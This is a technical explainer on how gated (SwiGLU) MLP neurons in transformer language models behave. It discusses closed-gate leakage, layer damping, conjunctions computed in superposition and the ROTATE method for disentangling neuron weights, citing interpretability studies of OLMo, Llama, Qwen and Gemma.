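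The gate and linear readings can each be positive or negative, so a gated neuron has four sign combinations. The table shows them for gate readings of 2 and −2 and linear readings of 3 and −3. Swish turns the gate readings into 1.76 and −0.24. The last two columns assume that the output vector points in the same direction as the linear input vector (strengthening) or in the opposite direction (weakening).

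| Gate reading | Linear reading | Activation | Direction read by a strengthening neuron | Direction read by a weakening neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | grows | shrinks |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | grows | shrinks |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | shrinks slightly | grows slightly |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | shrinks slightly | grows slightly |

For a given neuron, only the sign of the gate reading determines whether the direction grows or shrinks. Gerstner and Schütze point out, for example, that if the stream contains a weak expectation that the next word is *not* a verb, the conditional enrichment neuron for "review" responds to "review" by adding a little "minus review".

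How much a closed gate passes on depends on how far below zero its reading is. For gate readings t and −t,

Swish(−t) / Swish(t) = −e^−t

A Swish gate with a reading of −0.5 is closed, but it passes 61% as much as a gate with a reading of +0.5. The figure falls to 14% at a reading of −2 and 0.7% at −5. The leak itself is largest at −1.28, where Swish reaches its minimum of −0.278, and it shrinks on either side. Readings of −0.5 and −2.5 both give about −0.19. GELU reaches its minimum closer to zero, at −0.75, and its leak shrinks much faster below that point. At a reading of −3, Swish gives −0.14 and GELU gives −0.004.

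### GLUScope

Researchers usually begin to interpret a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. These rarely include texts on which the gate is closed, because the activations are then so small. Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda published in 2022, shows the top activations of each neuron in a range of models, but it doesn't separate them by the signs of the two readings. Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to make this separation.

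They ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts from Dolma, each cut to at most 1,024 tokens, which took about five days on one A100 GPU. For each sign combination, they saved its frequency, along with the average and the 16 most extreme values of four quantities: the gate reading, its Swish value, the linear reading and the activation. A text can appear only once in each list of extreme values, so one repetitive document cannot fill it.

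The saved data cover every neuron in the model, while the website shows only a few. Users can generate a page for any other neuron in a minute or less without running the model again. GLUScope can't directly handle mixture-of-experts models.

### A neuron that suppresses "again" and sometimes promotes it

Neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer of OLMo-7B, shows why the separate lists are useful. Gerstner and Schütze described it twice, with opposite signs for w_in and w_out. The signs from here on follow the GLUScope version, which is easier to follow. The output vector points towards "again", both read vectors point away from it, and a positive activation promotes the word. The 2025 paper's version describes the same neuron with positive and negative activations swapped.

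In 67.7% of cases, the gate is open and the linear reading is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector and makes "again" less likely. Gerstner and Schütze had expected the activation to be positive most of the time, because the two read vectors are similar. The strongest of the negative activations, which reach −5.12, tend to come just before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron helps to keep "again" out of the prediction when the right word is a similar adverb.

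When both readings are positive, the activation reaches 3.48, but the texts have no obvious theme. The strongest activation is on "door" and the second strongest is on the last syllable of "volcanoes". Gerstner and Schütze think that, because a model has more concepts than dimensions, the stream may sometimes point towards "minus again" for unrelated reasons, and that the neuron then corrects this by adding "again". They also found no pattern when the gate was closed and the linear reading was positive.

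The clearest cases are when both readings are negative, which happens 17.34% of the time. The largest activations in this group often occur where "again" is the next word or a plausible one, such as on "once" before "again". The stream already points towards "again" there, which makes both readings negative. Multiplying the slightly negative Swish value by the negative linear reading gives a positive activation, so the neuron promotes "again". The activation never exceeds 1.58, so a list of the strongest activations across all sign combinations would have missed these texts.

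The low peak is compatible with strong evidence for "again", because a closed Swish gate reduces the linear reading to at most 0.278 times its magnitude. An activation of magnitude 1.58 therefore requires a linear reading of magnitude at least 5.7. With a gate reading of +1.28 instead of −1.28, the same linear reading would have produced an activation of magnitude at least 5.7, which is larger than the neuron's strongest suppression of "again".

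A constant component in the stream could explain why the gate lets so much through at these tokens. If this component normally holds the gate open, as the 67.7% suggests, a strong "again" signal must cancel it before the gate can close. The gate reading would then often be only a little below zero, where the leak is largest. One could check this by comparing the gate readings in the GLUScope data with the readings after removing the stream's average direction.

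This neuron is a depletion neuron by its weights, and it suppresses "again" at two thirds of tokens, but it promotes "again" at many of the tokens where that word is most likely. Earlier researchers often treated GELU as "essentially the same activation as a ReLU", and Gerstner and Schütze believe they are the first to show that negative Swish values can play a crucial role in a transformer. Their evidence consists of weights and example texts for one neuron. They did not test whether removing its weak activations makes the model predict "again" less often.

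Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze return to such neurons as a group in *Weakening neurons* (2026), and attribute "outsize influence" to them in the subtitle. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the paper finds that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. The "again" neuron is a weakening neuron, and its most interpretable behaviour also occurs when its gate value is negative.

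### Removing only the negative gate readings

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested the negative side of the gate directly. To find neurons with unusual gate readings, they first ran a model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and rescaled each neuron's readings to mean zero and variance one. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between these readings and a normal distribution, which is the average distance the values must move to turn one distribution into the other. They call the neurons with the largest distances Wasserstein neurons. These neurons often give very different gate readings for similar inputs, and their readings depart from the normal distribution mostly on the negative side.

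In each layer, Kong and colleagues took the top 1% of neurons by this measure and replaced every negative gate reading with zero, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Swish(0) is zero, so these neurons wrote nothing when their gates were closed and behaved as before when their gates were open.

The experiment had two controls. One applied the same change to an equal number of random neurons. The other applied it to enough of the neurons with the *smallest* distances to raise the model's perplexity by the same amount. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a higher value means worse predictions.

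Changing Wasserstein neurons that made up 2% of each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 5% doubled that of Qwen3-8B. Changing random neurons had much less effect. To match the damage from changing 1% of Wasserstein neurons, Kong and colleagues had to change about 20% of the least unusual neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

Changing the two groups of neurons also affected different abilities. Kong and colleagues tested grammar with BLiMP and TSE, two large sets of sentence pairs where the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Only the change to the Wasserstein neurons caused large drops in accuracy, and the drops were smaller in Qwen than in the other two models. In Llama, the extra loss relative to the perplexity-matched control fell on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, not on nouns, main verbs,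 adjectives or adverbs.

The pattern was reversed on eight tests of reasoning, reading and general knowledge. In Llama, changing the Wasserstein neurons raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 11 for the matched control. The one exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. There, the error rate rose by 5 points with the Wasserstein neurons changed and by 2 with the control. Mistral and Qwen gave broadly similar results.

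The matched control makes this much stronger evidence than a drop in grammar scores alone, since almost any serious damage to a model will make its grammar worse. But the intervention removes two sign combinations, because it affects closed gates whether the linear reading is positive or negative. It also removes both the average of what the closed gates pass on and its variation from token to token. Later layers may rely on that average as a constant, so some of the damage may be unrelated to distinguishing between inputs. Replacing each negative Swish value with the neuron's average negative value would keep most of the constant and remove the variation.

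In the matched control, removing the leak through closed gates from a random 1% of neurons has little effect, but removing it from a fifth to a half of ordinary neurons does as much damage as removing it from the most unusual 1%.

### What closed gates do together

Dam and Gopalakrishnan began studying closed gates while trying to explain a 2025 finding by Patrawala and colleagues. In five of seven model families, what one layer adds to the stream partly opposes what the previous layer added, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Patrawala and colleagues interpreted this as one layer adding candidate features and the next selectively correcting the inappropriate ones, but they did not test that interpretation.

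Dam and Gopalakrishnan split the next layer's response into three parts. Let v be what the previous layer wrote. They run the next MLP twice, once on its normal input and once with v subtracted from that input, and measure how much the outputs point along v. As fractions of the length of v,

next layer's write along v = attention + co-writing − damping

Attention is what the next layer's attention writes along v. Co-writing is what that layer's MLP writes along v even when v is missing from its input. Damping is how much less the MLP writes along v because v is present. The two layers cancel when damping exceeds the sum of attention and co-writing.

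The equation is true by definition, so the findings are the sizes of its terms. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, co-writing is 0.208 and damping is 0.336, so the MLP alone writes against v by about 13% of its length. Damping exceeded the sum of attention and co-writing in nine of the ten gated models, by 0.135 to 0.244 in five and by no more than 0.048 in the other four. The exception was the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B, whose adjacent layers reinforce each other slightly.

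Closed gates cause damping because they reverse the sign of what strengthening neurons write. Suppose w_in and w_out are both a direction f of length 1 and the gate reading is −1.28. Ignoring normalisation, each additional unit of f in the stream makes the neuron subtract another 0.278 units of f. A single neuron does this only for its own direction. But a layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, most gates are closed, and in the middle layers more than half of the neurons are strengthening. Together, their small subtractions shrink the average direction that the MLP reads.

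To find which neurons damp v, Dam and Gopalakrishnan divided them into four groups by the state of the gate and by whether they are strengthening or weakening.

| Group | Contribution to the damping of the previous layer's write |
|---|---|
| closed, strengthening | 71% to 140% of the total |
| open, strengthening | −0.069 to −0.012 |
| open, weakening | 0.015 to 0.115 |
| closed, weakening | within 0.013 of zero |

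The first figure can exceed 100% because open strengthening neurons amplify v, which offsets part of the damping. Closed weakening neurons contribute almost nothing to the damping, which is consistent with the strong effect that *Weakening neurons* attributes to them. Damping measures only how the middle layers respond along one direction, so a neuron in the last layer, like the "again" neuron, can change a prediction without contributing to damping.

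The contraction also grew with training. In OLMo-1B, damping rose from 0.004 after 2 billion tokens to 0.304 after 3 trillion, while co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175. Adjacent layers began to cancel each other once damping exceeded the other two parts.

### No special treatment of the previous layer's write

If the next layer selectively corrects the previous one, it should damp that layer's write more than it damps comparable directions. Dam and Gopalakrishnan made three comparisons and found no such difference.

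They first compared v with a random direction. After they removed a few unusually large dimensions and each layer's average write, nine of the ten gated models damped the two almost equally, with differences of at most 9%. The tenth, Phi-3-mini, damped v 20% more. Without these removals, the models damped v 8% to 20% more than a random direction.

A random direction is a weak comparison, because anything a layer writes may overlap more with what the next layer reads. A better comparison is the direction the same layer wrote at another token in the document, with the damping still measured at the original token. In every model, the MLP damped the token's own v less, at 88% to 99% of the damping along the other token's write. With a write from another document, the range was 83% to 96%, so the MLP damped a write from an unrelated text at least as strongly as the one it was supposedly correcting.

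The third comparison addressed the evidence behind Patrawala and colleagues' conclusion that the correction is selective. They had broken down the layer's response to small changes in the stream into independent directions, some of which the layer shrinks and others it amplifies. The fifty directions that carried most of the previous write fell into two groups, one strongly shrunk and the other amplified. Dam and Gopalakrishnan reproduced this pattern on the same model and text, with 37% of the fifty strongly shrunk and 29% amplified. For another token's write, the figures were 41% and 16%, so the pattern does not depend on the write being the token's own.

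On average over directions, the next gated MLP writes against a direction by 15% to 46% of its size, but it amplifies between a fifth and a third of individual directions. Some features may still receive selective correction, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan note that testing this would require a list of the model's features.

### Training models without the negative side

To test whether the closed gates cause the cancellation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens of educational web text. They multiplied every negative Swish value by a factor λ, which they lowered gradually from 1 to 0 and then held at 0 for the last 118 million tokens. At λ = 0, a closed Swish gate passes nothing, so they applied Kong and colleagues' change to every neuron, but slowly enough for the weights to adapt. A control run used the same starting weights and data but left the gate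 unchanged. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B.

| Model | Cosine between adjacent layers' writes at the start | After training with the gate unchanged | After training with the negative side removed | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, three seeds | −0.184 | −0.170 | +0.021 | 0.165 nats |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one seed | −0.222 | −0.181 | +0.148 | 0.341 nats |

In Qwen, the damping of the previous write fell to −0.002, compared with 0.320 in the control. The open weakening neurons could have replaced the lost damping, since ungated models produce theirs through active neurons that write against what they read, but they replaced only a negligible amount. Additional training alone cannot explain the change, because the control run kept nearly all of its cancellation.

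The extra loss raises perplexity by 18% in Qwen and 41% in Llama. Qwen's gap was still narrowing when training stopped, so part of it may be a temporary effect of adapting. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained models with 51 million parameters from scratch. Those without the negative side reached a loss of 3.439, compared with 3.441 for normal ones, and had 32% of the normal models' damping. With two seeds, this comparison could not have detected a difference below about 0.01 nats, roughly SwiGLU's advantage over a ReLU gate in Shazeer's experiments. The small models also never developed cancellation, with or without the negative side.

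Removing the negative side abruptly is far more harmful. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed it from all MLPs of the ten pretrained models without further training, the models stopped working, with losses of 3.9 to 13.3 nats. Removing a matched amount of activation from open gates also broke the models, but it left the damping in place. Trained models therefore depend on what their closed gates pass on, as Kong and colleagues also found. This does not show that a model needs leaky gates to perform well, since one trained without them may learn to do the same work in another way.

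### Narrow strong responses and broad weak ones

If a neuron's gate is closed at 75% of tokens and its linear reading is equally likely to be positive or negative, the neuron has a strong positive response to at most 12.5% of tokens. Narrow detection describes only these tokens. The neuron can have a strong negative response to another 12.5%, as in the distractor example. At the remaining 75%, it still writes something, usually a small amount.

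The combined size of the weak responses depends on the scale of the gate readings. If the readings are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the linear reading is independent of them, closed gates account for about 6% of the neuron's mean squared activation. If a threshold closes the gate at 75% of tokens, that share rises to 29%. If the standard deviation is 3 and the gate is still closed at 75% of tokens, the share falls to 2%, because most negative readings are then too far below zero to produce much activation. A longer gate vector therefore weakens a neuron's responses outside the region it detects, and also makes the neuron better at rejecting distractors that close its gate.

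A description of a single neuron may reasonably ignore responses this small unless they follow a clear pattern, as with "again". Ignoring them is riskier when analyzing a whole layer. Researchers often add a direction to the stream to steer a model, or follow a feature from one layer to the next. If the next MLP writes against that direction, they might conclude that the model is suppressing the feature, but on average a gated MLP writes against a direction regardless of what it represents. Measuring the response to a random direction, and to the same layer's write at another token, would show how much of the opposition is specific to the feature.

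## Interference and conjunctions in superposition

The interference on a read vector depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the model stores.

### How much a read vector picks up by accident

Random directions in d dimensions have cosines of about 1/√d with each other, so m features active at strength 1 cause interference with a standard deviation of

√(m/d)

in units of one feature's strength. If the strengths differ, the sum of their squares replaces m, so one feature at strength 10 interferes as much as 100 features at strength 1.

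With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.156. The reading is about 1 for an active feature and about 0 for an absent one. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from both values, so the neuron makes a mistake on about one input in 1,500.

That is a good detector, but a model has to run many of them. If it stores a million features and tests for all of them with this threshold, about 690 absent features will seem present at every token, compared with 100 that are present. A threshold of 0.8 removes nearly all the false detections but misses about ten of the 100 present features.

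Normalisation scales a feature's signal and the interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A stream with 100 random features at strength 1 has a length of about 10, and RMSNorm stretches it to 64. A feature at strength 1 then reads 6.4, and the interference has a standard deviation of 1. The earlier comparison of one read vector with two used a target strength of 2 and noise of 1, which corresponds to 1,024 equally strong features in the same stream.

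### Which distractors a second read vector rejects

A second read vector has no advantage over a threshold when interference is spread evenly over all directions. It can help when the interference comes from a few strong features related to the target, because those features lie in particular directions that training can exploit.

As before, let θ be the angle between the two read vectors, u the direction halfway between them and v the direction along which they differ. A distractor with components p along u and q along v, where p is positive, gives the readings cos(θ/2)p + sin(θ/2)q and cos(θ/2)p − sin(θ/2)q. One of them is negative exactly when

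|q| > p / tan(θ/2)

In the plane of the read vectors, the distractor must therefore be more than 90° − θ/2 from the target direction. This threshold is 45° for orthogonal read vectors and 30° for read vectors 120° apart.

A single read vector with a threshold can also separate the target from its distractors unless the target is a weighted average of them. The second read vector is therefore most useful when the target is such an average and each distractor satisfies the inequality.

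Even then, the two read vectors reliably reject a distractor only when it is active alone. If the earlier distractors 2u + 3.46v and 2u − 3.46v are both active, their sum is 4u, which looks like a strong target.

### A conjunction by bias and by product

The conjunction "A and B" is true when both features are present, so its most obvious distractors are A alone and B alone. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from the fact that one ReLU neuron can compute it. If α and β are the strengths of A and B, and each is either 0 or 1, then

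ReLU(α + β − 1)

is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The neuron needs one read vector, the sum of the two feature directions, and a bias.

A gated neuron can read A with its gate and B with its linear input, so its activation is Swish(α) × β. It needs no bias, because the activation is zero if either reading is zero. In the geometry above, A and B lie exactly 45° on either side of the target, on the boundary between acceptance and rejection.

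The two methods differ most when the strength of a feature varies. If A has strength 2 and B is absent, the ReLU neuron outputs 1, the same as when both are present at strength 1. Changing its weights or bias can't solve this in general, because A + B is the average of 2A and 2B, so a ReLU neuron that fires on A + B must also fire on at least one of the other two. The gated neuron outputs zero for both 2A and 2B. Normalisation would remove this difference in strength if A were alone in the stream, but not if it were one of a hundred active features.

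The table compares the two neurons when 100 other features are active in 4,096 dimensions. A feature at strength 1 then gives a reading of 6.4, and each reading has noise of 1. The ReLU neuron subtracts 6.4 from the sum of the readings. All figures are percentages of each neuron's noise-free response to A and B together, and the errors are root-mean-square deviations from the noise-free response.

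| Input | Sum with a bias: response | Sum with a bias: error | Gated product: response | Gated product: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 22% | 100% | 22% |
| A alone (gate feature) | 0% | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| B alone (linear feature) | 0% | 16% | 0% | 9% |
| neither | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 1.5% |
| A at double strength, no B | 100% | 22% | 0% | 31% |
| A and B at half strength | 0% | 16% | 24% | 12% |

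When only A is present, the two neurons' errors are equally large, but the ReLU neuron's errors are never negative and average 9%, while the gated neuron's can be positive or negative and average zero. The gated neuron's errors therefore tend to cancel when a later layer combines many such neurons. When only B is present, the gated neuron's average error is 3%, because noise opens the gate further than it closes it.

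The bias works better when neither feature is present, as is usual for most pairs. It also outputs zero when the two readings are equally weak, while the product falls off gradually. Zero is correct if weak readings are mostly noise, but the product preserves some of the information if they reflect real but uncertain evidence.

A larger bias would make the ReLU neuron more selective. Subtracting 9.6 instead of 6.4 cuts the error for A alone from 16% to 2% of the response to both features. But it also halves that response, so noise varies it by 44% instead of 22%. A constant component in the stream could also give the gate a threshold, which would suppress the response to B alone. With a threshold on the linear reading, the neuron would still respond to A alone, because the gate would be open and the neuron would subtract its output vector.

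Neither method prevents false positives from a third feature, C, that resembles both A and B. If C has a cosine of 0.5 with each, then C at strength 2 produces the same two readings as A and B together at strength 1, so both neurons respond fully.

### All pairs at once

A model with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise conjunctions, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. That is far too many for each pair to have its own neuron. Hänni and colleagues show that a layer can use each neuron to help compute many conjunctions if only a few features are active at a time.

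In this construction, every neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B shows whether both features are present. No neuron computes "A and B" by itself, and each contributes to many conjunctions.

Suppose that 10,000 neurons each read a random 5% of the 1,000 features. About 25 neurons then read both A and B. If A is active with two other features but B is not, some of the 25 respond because they also read one of the others. Their average response is about 0.10 instead of zero, and by chance it is higher for some pairs. With 20 active features, the average would be about 0.95, which is too high to be useful, so sharing neurons works only if features are sparse.

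Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features and a large total number of features n, a number of neurons proportional to (log n)⁸/ε² is enough to read every conjunction with an error below ε. This number grows much more slowly than n², but the eighth power makes it large in practice. With a constant of 1, natural logarithms and ε = 0.1, the formula gives fewer neurons than there are pairs of features only when n is above about 400,000. Hänni and colleagues were not trying to find the smallest practical layer, so this result is weak evidence of what trained models can do.

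The result assumes that each feature has its own input coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, the theorem gives about √n/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a suitable choice of feature directions, while the paper's abstract gives the larger figure n^(2/3). Stacking such layers compounds their errors, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that round values back towards whole numbers. With these layers and m active features, a deep network needs a width of about n^(2/3)m² and twice as many layers as the logical circuit it emulates.

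They also show that a layer with random weights and about 1/ε² neurons, again ignoring logarithmic factors, can make all the conjunctions readable without biases when each feature has its own input coordinate. The read-off adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracts the rest. The two groups cancel on average if only one feature is present, but if both are present, the first group responds more strongly because the features' contributions reinforce each other there.

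Layers of ordinary neurons can therefore compute conjunctions without a second read vector and even without a threshold. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the first construction spreads each conjunction across many neurons. A model with few conditional detectors could thus still compute many conjunctions.

### What products add

The idea behind the proof for random weights comes from neurons that square their readings. For these neurons, the read-off for A and B weights each neuron by the product of its weights for the two features. Hänni and colleagues give no neuron count for this case, but one can be derived with linear algebra for neurons that multiply two readings.

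If x has r dimensions, the product (f_A · x)(f_B · x) is a weighted sum of products of two coordinates of x. There are r(r + 1)/2 distinct coordinate products, including squares, and a bilinear neuron can compute each one exactly. So r(r + 1)/2 neurons are enough to read off the product for every pair of features, however many features share the r dimensions. A SwiGLU layer needs twice as many, because it takes two neurons with opposite gates to compute an exact product.

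The 11,008 neurons in one layer of OLMo-7B could do this for a subspace of 104 dimensions. Interference still limits the read-off, which is the product of two noisy readings. With five features active in the subspace, the noise on each reading would be √(5/104), or 0.22, compared with a signal of 1. With 50 active features, the noise would be 0.69, and most conjunctions would be unreadable.

The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with r, so for a fixed level of overlap the number of multiplying neurons only needs to grow as (log n)². The ReLU construction for inputs in superposition needs about √n neurons. Multiplying neurons therefore scale better than the best of these ReLU constructions, but both figures are upper bounds, and someone may yet find a ReLU construction that scales as well.

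### Limits that apply to any neuron

These constructions make every conjunction readable, but the read-off vectors are not part of the layer. A model that passes a particular list of conjunctions to the next layer has to store that list in its weights. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use this to prove a lower bound on the number of neurons. A network design that can compute any list of k conjunctions needs a different parameter setting for each list, so its parameters must hold at least on the order of k log k bits. With square weight matrices and a constant number of bits per parameter, that requires at least on the order of √(k log k) neurons.

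The bound doesn't depend on the activation function, so gating can raise the limit only by adding parameters. A version of the bound holds even if the network makes some mistakes. Specifying one pair from a million features takes about 39 bits. An MLP layer of OLMo-7B has about 135 million weights, or 2.2 billion bits at 16 bits each, so it can't compute an arbitrary list of more than about 56 million conjunctions without error.

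The counts for all pairs at once can be lower than the bound because "all pairs" is a single fixed list, which takes no information to specify. For arbitrary lists, Adler and Shavit give a construction that comes close to the bound. When the number of active features is fixed, it computes without errors using about √k × log k neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. Their abstract gives a slightly smaller figure, √(k log k).

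The width of the stream sets a separate limit. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Ball and the Box* how many dimensions a stored vector needs if a separate unit tests each pair by adding two readings and applying a threshold. Every unit has to be right, so the largest errors matter. Among n absent features, the largest reading is about λ₀ = √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero. Among m active features, the most extreme readings are about λ₁ = √(2 ln m) standard deviations from 1.

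With σ = √(m/d), the lowest sum for a pair that is present is then 2 − 2λ₁σ, and the highest for a pair with one member present is 1 + λ₁σ + λ₀σ. A threshold fits between them if

d > m(3λ₁ + λ₀)²

With a million stored features, this requires about 1,370 dimensions for ten active features and 20,600 for 100. A stream of 4,096 dimensions could support about 25 active features. The best threshold is above the midpoint of 1.5 because pairs with one member present far outnumber pairs with both and so produce larger extremes. Li and colleagues prove that the formula is exact to first order as the numbers of active and stored features grow, so the values for ten or 100 active features are approximate.

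The same reasoning applies to products. If a later unit thresholds the product of the two readings, the requirement becomes

(1 − λ₁σ)² > (1 + λ₁σ)λ₀σ

This takes about 1,040 dimensions for ten active features and 14,100 for 100, so the product needs between a quarter and a third fewer dimensions. This saving disappears as the number of stored features grows with the number of active ones fixed, because both requirements then approach 2m ln n. Multiplying the readings can therefore tolerate more interference than adding them, even for features of equal strength, but the benefit is modest.

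### What trained toy models learn

Existence proofs don't show that training finds such solutions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a test in which a network with 50 ReLU neurons must apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Bhagat and colleagues later argued that networks trained on this task with squared error mostly exploit a mixing term and do not really compute in superposition.

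Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, changed the loss to the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones. The trained network represented each feature with a sparse binary code, in which a small set of neurons responds to the feature, and recovered the features with a linear read-off. Hand-designed codes of the same form had a loss about 1.1 to 1.2 times the trained network's, so this description captures most of what the network does.

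Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained one-layer ReLU networks to compute all pairwise conjunctions, with a separate coordinate for each input and output. The networks learned a circuit with binary weights that spreads each computation over as many neurons as possible, which makes it much denser than the random construction of Hänni and colleagues. Training can thus produce circuits in which computations share neurons, but the form of these circuits depends on the task and the loss.

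No one seems to have published a toy model of superposition trained with gated neurons. The closest model is from Scherlis and colleagues in 2022, in which a few neurons with quadratic activations approximate polynomials of degree two. Hänni and colleagues note that this model requires features of declining importance and does not cover inputs in superposition.

The missing experiment is to train gated and ungated networks with equal parameter counts on the pairwise conjunctions while varying the strengths of the features. If all features had strength 0 or 1, an ungated neuron could use its bias to do most of what a product can. Varying the strengths by a factor of two or more would test the case in which no single ReLU neuron can replace a gated one.

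## Separating the concepts that one neuron reads

A gated neuron can mix concepts in two ways. Each of its read vectors can be a sum of several feature directions, so any of those features raises the reading. The neuron can also have a different function for each combination of signs of its two readings. Researchers usually describe neurons from the texts that activate them most strongly, and these descriptions can miss much of both kinds of mixing.

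### Mixtures within a read vector and between signs

Suppose the gate vector is the sum of three feature directions and the linear input vector is the sum of three others. Multiplying the two readings gives nine products, one for each pair of a gate feature and a linear feature. Only one or two of these pairs may be useful to the model. The rest do little harm if their features rarely occur together, but the neuron still responds to them. Describing the neuron therefore requires knowing which pairs occur in text and with what signs, as well as the features in each vector.

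The signs matter because the inputs that produce the strongest positive and negative activations lie in different directions. If the read vectors are equally long, these are the directions of their sum and difference, which are orthogonal, so the features along them can be unrelated. Even the weak activations from a closed gate can have a clear meaning, as in the "again" neuron of Gerstner and Schütze.

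A list of top activations shows only part of what a neuron does. If the list ranks texts by positive activation, it leaves out those where the activation is negative and the neuron subtracts its output vector. And because the activation grows faster than the readings, the top twenty texts could all be about one concept, even if another concept with slightly lower readings is more common.

### ROTATE

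Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, present a method called ROTATE that splits a weight vector into several directions without running the model on any text. They call these directions vocabulary channels. The method relies on the kurtosis of a vector's vocabulary projection, the statistic that Gerstner and Schütze used to choose neurons for their case studies. In 2025, Hong and colleagues had identified output vectors in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that strongly promote a single concept. The median vector of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. ROTATE therefore looks for directions of high kurtosis near a given weight vector w:

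1. Draw a random vector h and reflect w in the plane perpendicular to it, which gives v = w − 2(h · w)h/‖h‖².
2. Project v onto the vocabulary and calculate the kurtosis K of the token scores. Adjust h by gradient descent to minimise −λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises distance from the original vector.
3. Save v as a channel. Mask the tokens whose scores are furthest from the average, so that later rounds ignore them.
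4. Start again with a new h, for 50 rounds in total.

Despite the method's name, each round uses a reflection. A reflection preserves the length of w and can turn it into any other vector of the same length, so a true rotation would add nothing. In thousands of dimensions, a random h is nearly orthogonal to w, so the search starts very close to w.

The masking is essential. When Avrahamy and colleagues left it out, 20 rounds mostly produced the same direction, and the channels accounted for 19% of the length of the weight vector instead of 78%. With masking, runs from different random starts produced much the same channels, and the average cosine similarity between matched pairs was 0.9.

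However, the channels are not simply pieces of the weight vector w. In the best-scoring settings, two channels of the same vector had an average cosine of 0.22 in magnitude. If this similarity arises only because both resemble w, each has a cosine of about 0.47 with w, and nearly four fifths of its squared length lies in directions orthogonal to w. The channels' top tokens also differ from those of w. In Gemma-2-2B-it, 97% of the channels' top tokens rank below the top 200 in the projection of w, and their median rank is 122,302 out of 256,000.

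Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE reveals tokens that ordinary vocabulary projection misses. But the search could introduce tokens that the neuron doesn't read, because there are so many directions near a vector that rotating it slightly can raise the score of almost any token. A channel's readability is therefore weak evidence by itself, and whether the channel predicts the neuron's behaviour matters more.

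### Testing the channels

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two of Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel based on its top tokens and the texts that matched it best, then wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the fitting sentences produced significantly higher peak activations in the neuron than the others.

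The comparison used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It replaced each neuron's channels with the 15 dictionary directions most aligned with the neuron's weight vector. These directions were described in two ways, and the table shows the better of the two.

| Layer | ROTATE channels that passed | Sparse-autoencoder directions that passed | Random baseline |
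|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

With either method of description, the autoencoder directions passed between 33% and 49% of the time. ROTATE did clearly better, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed. A pass is also weaker evidence than the 5% significance level implies, because the random baseline passed about a fifth of the time.

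A second test measured how much of a neuron's behaviour the channels cover. For each of 100 texts that strongly activated a neuron, a language model had to pick the description of the best-matching channel from a list of five. It picked correctly for 49% to 60% of texts with ROTATE and 36% to 49% with the autoencoders. Random guessing would be correct for 20%.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from a neuron's gate vector. They assigned each of the neuron's 1,000 most strongly activating texts to the channel with the largest dot product with the input. Removing a channel brought the activation close to zero on texts assigned to it and had little effect on texts assigned to other channels. This shows that one direction can account for most of a neuron's activation on a text. Choosing the channel by its dot product with the input makes the contrast larger, though. A stricter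 control would remove directions that are as close to the input and the gate vector as the channels are, but have ordinary kurtosis.

To test the output vector, they replaced a token's embedding with a scaled copy of the vector, in a prompt that led the model to repeat what it was given, and collected the words it produced. Removing a channel from the vector made that channel's top tokens 87% to 90% less frequent. Removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average, but this varied widely between cases. The channels therefore hold separable content. But the vector is inserted at the model's input, hundreds of times longer than usual, so the test shows what the model can decode from it rather than what the neuron contributes in its own layer.

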